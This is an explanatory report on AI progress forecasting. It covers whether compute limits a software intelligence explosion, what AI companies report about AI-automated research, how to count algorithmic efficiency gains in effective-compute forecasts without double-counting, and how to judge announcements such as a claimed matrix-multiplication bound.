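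The data cannot show which of the two versions is correct. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed that it was always one third of training computation, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of full-size experiments therefore never changes in their data, although the second version is supposed to measure how companies adjust that number. They acknowledge that the one-third estimate could be badly wrong.

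The first estimate also depends on how the price of computation is calculated. With a different method, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 would mean that computation eventually becomes a bottleneck. With 1,000 times as many researchers, research effort would grow about 16-fold at an elasticity of 0.89, compared with 330-fold at 2.58.

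Skilled researchers can avoid some experiments by choosing more promising ideas, designing tests more carefully, and using scaling laws to predict the results of large runs from small ones. If tests at a thousandth of full size were reliable, a company could run 1,000 times as many. But a fixed advantage does not remove the bottleneck, because researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments as the largest models grow. Small tests can also be misleading. For example, the advantage of new optimisers shrinks in larger models.

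Before Whitfill and Wu published their estimates, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) called a shortage of computation one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also considers the months it takes to train each new generation of models. It concludes that both obstacles would slow progress, but that plausible workarounds might still allow an explosion.

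Better algorithms could shorten training. If a run takes three months, a threefold gain in efficiency would let a developer train an equally capable model in one month. Developers can also keep improving an existing model through post-training, without repeating the whole run. Chan and colleagues note that no one knows how much these approaches can help.

In work published by Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill treated computation for experiments as a research input alongside staff. This computation accounts for about two thirds of research spending and has grown 3.7-fold a year. Including it raises the growth rate of research inputs from about 0.86 to 1.15 in Tadepalli's units, which would lower the efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.80, too low for a self-sustaining acceleration. Tadepalli uses the higher growth rate only as the upper end of a range, in a model that does not include experiments.

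Adding more AI labour can bring limited gains even when experiments are quick. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up NanoGPT training, where one experiment takes only minutes. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People continued to find improvements, at an estimated labour cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run, but they suggest that a lack of good ideas can limit progress as much as a lack of chips.

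AI companies could settle much of this dispute by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computation. In 2025, Ho and Whitfill called for experiments. As a cheaper alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both. If doubling the researchers helped almost as much as doubling both, computation would not be much of a bottleneck.

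### What AI companies have observed

In September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its rate of progress that it could attribute to AI, even though AI was already doing much of the company's work. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from about 1% earlier in 2026 to 26% in August.

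Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but this has not doubled the rate of progress. Amdahl's law can explain why. An eightfold speedup in coding would double overall progress only if coding had previously taken at least 57% of the time, and planning, waiting for experiments and interpreting results take time too. Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful work, so the real gain in coding was probably smaller.

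In July 2026, OpenAI announced that the share of its research computation used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This is a measure of research input, not of results. If algorithms improved faster in response, the older estimates are too low, and if they did not, the return to research has fallen. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to tell which is true.

AI systems are also improving at choosing the next step in research, which is harder to automate than coding. In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

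Chan and colleagues, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, conclude that productivity gains have not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it. This agrees with the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues but does not independently confirm it, because it relies on their paper. A better test would require data on how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. No company has published how much it spends on running AI for research, although this share may be changing fastest.

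## How to count algorithmic gains in a forecast

Many AI forecasts assume that a capability becomes possible once the largest training runs reach a certain amount of effective compute. An efficiency gain makes the forecast date earlier by an amount that depends on the size of the gain and how fast effective compute is already growing. When calculating this, forecasters can easily count the same gain twice.

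### The factors of effective compute

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, multiplies three factors to get the effective compute of the largest training run: the money spent on computation, the FLOP each dollar buys, and the quality of the software. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* works in much the same way. Investment and hardware prices determine the "physical FLOP" available in a given year, and an adjustment for algorithmic progress turns them into "effective FLOP". Neither formula has a separate factor for utilisation, so a faster kernel has no obvious place in them. Adding one gives

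effective compute = spending × chip performance per dollar × utilisation × algorithmic efficiency.

Chip performance per dollar is the number of operations a dollar of chip time would deliver at the peak rate. In the example run, a chip-hour costs $2, so each dollar buys 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP at peak. Multiplying that by the $8.8 million spent and by 40% utilisation gives the run's 6.3 × 10^24 nominal FLOP. If new methods then cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third of what it was, the same run would count as 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute.

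| Factor | Recent growth per year | Gains that belong here |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3.4-fold | Larger budgets |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | New chips, lower prices, number formats with a higher peak rate |
| Utilisation | No clear trend | Better kernels, less waiting for data, Strassen-type methods |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 3-fold | Mixture-of-experts, better optimisers, better training data |

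Together, these rates make effective compute grow about 15-fold a year. The threefold rate for algorithms is near the low end of the better-supported estimates.

Multiplying the growth rates assumes that the factors are independent, which they probably are not. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that algorithmic progress depends on the computation available for experiments. In such a model, the two growth rates eventually rise and fall in proportion. If growth in computation, for both experiments and training, slowed from 5-fold to 2.2-fold a year, algorithmic progress would eventually slow from 3-fold to 1.7-fold, and effective compute would grow only 3.9-fold a year. A forecaster who changed only the growth in computation would get 6.7-fold.

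### Counting the same gain twice

Developers and researchers usually report training computation in nominal FLOP, so the figure already includes gains in utilisation. Suppose a new matrix multiplication method makes a training run 10% faster. With the same budget, the developer can train the same model on 10% more text. The formula 6ND then gives 10% more computation, even though the chips executed no more operations. A forecaster who uses the trend in reported computation has already counted this gain. If the forecaster also raised algorithmic efficiency by 10%, the forecast would show a gain of 21% instead of 10%.

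If the developer keeps the run the same size and spends less, the nominal FLOP stay the same but each dollar buys more of them, so the gain looks like cheaper hardware. The gain doesn't belong under algorithmic progress in either case.

The gain from a faster kernel can still be mistaken for algorithmic progress. When a developer publishes only the number of chips and the length of the run, researchers have to assume a utilisation. If they assume 40% but the kernel raised it to 44%, they underestimate the computation by about 9%. The model then performs better than its estimated computation would predict, and a statistical analysis attributes the difference to better algorithms. A forecaster who uses that analysis and adds the kernel's gain separately counts it twice.

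Number formats cause a similar problem. DeepSeek-V3's training ran at a speed equal to 35% of its chips' 16-bit peak, or 17% of their 8-bit peak. Multiplying the 8-bit peak by 35% would double the estimated computation without any real gain.

A forecast also has to take its rate of algorithmic progress and its assumption about how much extra computation helps from the same analysis, because the rate depends on that assumption. The index by Ho and colleagues, for example, fits 22-fold algorithmic progress a year if extra computation has a weak effect on capability, and 2.7-fold if it has a stronger one. Combining the 22-fold rate with the stronger effect would predict a gain of 0.22 × ln(4.5 × 22) = 1.01 units of capability a year, almost twice the 0.55 that the best models achieved.

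### How much time a one-off gain saves

Suppose effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, and a milestone needs R times as much of it as developers use today. The milestone is then ln R / ln g years away. A one-off gain by a factor of s reduces the remaining growth from R to R/s, so the milestone arrives

ln s / ln g

years sooner. R cancels out, which means that the gain saves the same amount of time whether the milestone is one year away or ten.

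The table gives the time saved at four growth rates. The lowest, 3, applies if training computation stops growing and algorithms keep improving threefold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses 10 as a conservative estimate. If computation grows fivefold a year, the rate is 15 with threefold algorithmic progress and 30 with sixfold progress.

| One-off gain | s | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 15 | g = 30 |
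|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's kernel for Gemini | 1.01 | 3.3 days | 1.6 days | 1.3 days | 1.1 days |
| One level of Strassen's method, in matrix products that take 70% of the run | 1.10 | 30 days | 15 days | 12 days | 10 days |
| The same, if matrix products took the whole run | 8/7 | 44 days | 21 days | 18 days | 14 days |
| A doubling | 2 | 7.6 months | 3.6 months | 3.1 months | 2.4 months |
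| Matrix products that take no time | 3.3 | 13 months | 6.3 months | 5.3 months | 4.2 months |
| A thousandfold gain | 1,000 | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 2.6 years | 2.0 years |

A given gain saves less time when AI is already progressing faster. Even a thousandfold gain saves only two to three years at the three higher rates, because developers would soon have had that much effective compute without it.

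These figures assume that growth stays constant, that the leading developer adopts the gain at once and uses the whole saving for a larger run, and that capability depends only on effective compute. If the developer uses the saving to finish early instead, a 1% gain shortens a 90-day run by 0.9 days, compared with the 1.3 days saved by training a larger model. Both figures come from the same saving, so adding them would count it twice. Developers also release major models months apart, so saving a few days may not change any release date.

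The formula also assumes that the gain comes on top of the trend, which is often wrong. Past growth in effective compute came partly from many improvements of this kind. If engineers find about as many faster kernels this year as last year, the new kernels only continue the trend, and the forecast should not change.

### Gains that change the growth rate

A lasting change in the growth rate matters much more than a one-off gain of the same size. If algorithmic progress rises from 3-fold to 3.3-fold a year, g rises from 15 to 16.5. A milestone five years away then arrives about two months sooner, and one ten years away about four months sooner. A single 10% gain would bring either milestone forward by 13 days.

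An efficiency gain can raise growth for a while if it also speeds up research. With a feedback strength of 0.6, estimated from the work of Cunningham and colleagues, a 1% gain eventually grows to about 2.5%. At g = 15, that equals about 3.3 days of progress instead of 1.3, though the extra days come only as later discoveries arrive. Even if the feedback were strong enough to sustain itself, one faster kernel would contribute little to it compared with everything else.

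Innovations whose benefit depends on scale can also add to growth. Under the formulas of Gundlach and colleagues, if budgets grew fivefold a year, the gain from rebalancing parameters and text would grow about 1.9-fold a year. The benefit of some new optimisers may instead shrink with scale. Forecasters should therefore use the gain expected at the size of the future run, not the gain measured in a small experiment.

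The saving from a lower matrix multiplication exponent also grows with the size of the matrices, but matrices in language models grow slowly. If computation grows fivefold a year and developers divide the increase evenly between parameters and text, the number of parameters grows 2.2-fold. If depth and width grow in proportion, the matrices become only 1.3 times as wide each year. For matrices of width n, lowering the exponent from 3 to 2.25 reduces the number of multiplications by a factor of n^0.75 if the constant factors are equal, so the saving would grow 1.2-fold a year.

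Even this growth would soon stop mattering, because an ideal method with exponent 2.25 would already bring a training run with 16,384-by-16,384 matrices very close to the 3.3-fold speedup limit set by Amdahl's law. In a forecast, the faster method would still count as a one-off gain.

### When good text runs short

So far the calculation has treated all effective compute as equally useful. Davidson lists the lack of data and training environments as a limitation of the compute-centric model. Such a model can be too optimistic if developers run out of good text, because they then have to spend extra compute on larger models rather than on more tokens.

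The Chinchilla scaling law gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. Suppose a developer starts with the example run, which trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and can't find any more good text. The table compares this developer's loss above the irreducible 1.69 with that of a developer who can increase parameters and text equally.

| Growth in computation | Loss if text grows too | Loss if text stays at 15 trillion tokens | Growth that would give the same loss with enough text |
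|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.117 | 0.122 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 0.082 | 0.101 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 0.058 | 0.092 | 48 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.084 | 87 |

The shortage of text hardly matters at first. But a hundredfold increase in computation helps the developer only as much as a 26-fold increase would with enough text, and even unlimited computation helps no more than an 87-fold increase would.

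At that point, learning more from each token helps much more than cheaper arithmetic. Suppose the developer has already increased computation 100-fold. Doubling it would raise the equivalent growth in the last column from 26 to about 33, a factor of only 1.27. A method that learned twice as much from each token would raise it to about 71, a factor of 2.8. In the original run, the same method would have raised equivalent growth by a factor of only 1.8.

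A forecaster therefore has to give faster matrix multiplication less weight when text is scarce. In this example, a 10% saving in computation would help only about as much as a 4% saving would with enough text, so it would bring a milestone forward by correspondingly less. Better data selection and methods that learn more from each text would become more valuable.

The numbers are rough, because the Chinchilla team fitted the law to much smaller runs and the law treats every token as new and equally useful. Developers can also repeat text or have models write more. Genewein and colleagues suggest that models could train on data from their own interactions with simulations and the real world, which might make the data shortage fairly easy to overcome. Cheaper computation would then become more valuable again, because developers would use computation to produce the data. Much would depend on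 the cost of running models, because generating the interactions means running a finished model.

### How forecasting models treat algorithms

Published forecasting models differ mainly in whether they take the rate of algorithmic progress as given or try to explain it. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind extrapolate a fixed rate. Davidson's model calculates the rate from research spending and how much of the research AI can do. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI's effect on the world economy, investors choose how much to spend on chips and on research into better hardware and software. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, also includes AI's contribution to research. Tadepalli describes its 2025 model as measuring all research in a single unit.

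| Model | How algorithms enter | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Each doubling of total past research spending gives 1.25 doublings of efficiency | Assumed 2.5-year doubling time and rough spending data | Leaves out data, and depends heavily on how fast AI automates research |
| *GATE* | Investment in software research adds to a stock of effective FLOP | A model of the cost of effective compute | A single stock can hide differences between kinds of gains |
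| AI Futures Project | Total research effort drives progress | A standard economic growth model from 1995 | Enough weak researchers can replace any strong one |
| Genewein and colleagues | Efficiency grows 3-fold a year | Published studies of image and language models | Small errors in the rate compound over a decade |

Davidson's figure of 1.25 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of spending is deliberately cautious. Most measurements in particular areas of AI showed efficiency doubling every one to two years, but Davidson assumed 2.5 years for the algorithms needed to train human-level AI. With the same spending data, a doubling time of one year would raise the figure to about 3.1. Davidson estimates that a more aggressive assumption would bring human-level AI forward by two to five years.

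Davidson also expected effective compute to grow more slowly than it has since. In a simple version of the model without AI automation, Davidson assumed that effective compute would have to grow 10,000-fold for AI to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. This would take eight years at an average growth of about 3.2-fold a year, but 3.4 years at 15-fold a year. Davidson expected growth to slow once the largest training run could no longer take up a larger share of the world's chips, and that slowdown could still happen.

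When the full model includes AI's help with research, its median falls to about three years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) objects that this result depends mostly on the speed and limits of research automation, which are highly uncertain. A small gain in algorithmic efficiency can therefore affect the forecast much less than a change in one assumption about automation.

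An advantage of *GATE* is that algorithmic progress responds to economic incentives. Investors can shift money from chips to software when software is the cheaper way to get more effective compute. But *GATE* measures computation for training and for running AI systems in the same unit, so it can overstate how widely some gains help. A better optimiser, for example, makes training cheaper but doesn't make the finished model cheaper to run.

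Genewein and colleagues' calculation is the easiest to check. They multiply 1.5-fold growth in chip performance per dollar, 2.5-fold growth in investment and 3-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency to get 11.25, which they round down to 10. They attribute the 3 partly to studies of image classifiers, but the two they cite found rates of 1.7 and 2.5. The estimate of 2.7 for language models is closer to 3.

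The uncertainty compounds over time. Growth of 10-fold a year means a 10-billion-fold increase in a decade. With the same growth in chips and investment, the increase would be 60-million-fold if algorithmic progress were 1.6-fold a year, and 33-trillion-fold if it were 6-fold. Genewein and colleagues themselves warn about this compounding and recommend consulting current estimates.

A fixed growth rate is good enough for judging a small efficiency gain over the next year or two. Judging a gain large enough to change how research works requires a model with feedback, preferably one like Tadepalli's that separates what AI can do from how much it costs to run. None of these models needs an exponent for matrix multiplication, because they work with the cost of computation or the efficiency of training as a whole.

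### Judging a new announcement

A forecaster can turn most announcements into a number of days in six steps:

1. Decide which factor of effective compute the gain belongs to.
2. Check whether outsiders have confirmed it and whether a working implementation exists.
3. Find the gain over the best existing method, on current chips and at the sizes developers use.
4. For a faster kernel or matrix method, use Amdahl's law to calculate the speed-up of the whole run.
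5. Leave out whatever the trend already includes.
6. Calculate ln s / ln g, and repeat with a lower and a higher g.

AlphaEvolve's kernel for Gemini passes the first four steps easily. It raises utilisation, and Google uses it in training and reports its effect on the whole run. At g = 15, the 1% gain is worth at most 1.3 days of progress. It probably adds nothing to the trend, which already includes regular kernel improvements.

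A method with OpenAI's exponent of 9/4 would also affect utilisation, because it would use fewer operations while the nominal FLOP stayed the same. The upper bound has strong outside support, but the lower bound still needs independent confirmation, and Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* reports that OpenAI withdrew three other papers in October because of a sign error. The forecast doesn't depend on whether the lower bound is correct, because a proof that no method can have a lower exponent doesn't make any existing method faster. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) notes that the November paper offers no faster algorithm and no speed-up for AI chips.

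The announcement fails at the third step because no one has shown that a method with an exponent near 9/4 saves time on matrices of practical size. Even Pass's explicit algorithm has enormous constant factors. The speedup factor for current training is therefore s = 1. Since ln 1 = 0, the forecast doesn't change, whatever the growth rate.

A forecaster may still want to allow for later discoveries based on the proof. Suppose there is a 1% chance that they soon make every matrix product twice as fast. If matrix products take 70% of a run, the run would become 1.54 times as fast, which is worth 58 days at g = 15. At a 1% chance, the expected gain is about 14 hours.

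The lower bound would rule out almost nothing of practical value. If a method had no overhead, its running time would fall in proportion to the number of multiplications. For 16,384-by-16,384 matrices, an exponent of 2.25 would then cut the matrix products in the 11-day example run to about eight minutes, and an exponent of 2 would cut them to less than one. If OpenAI is right, the bound would rule out that further saving of about seven minutes.

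The proofs could matter more to a forecast as evidence of how much mathematical research AI systems can do, since an AI model wrote them. A forecaster should use them to estimate how far AI can automate research, not how efficiently AI can be trained.
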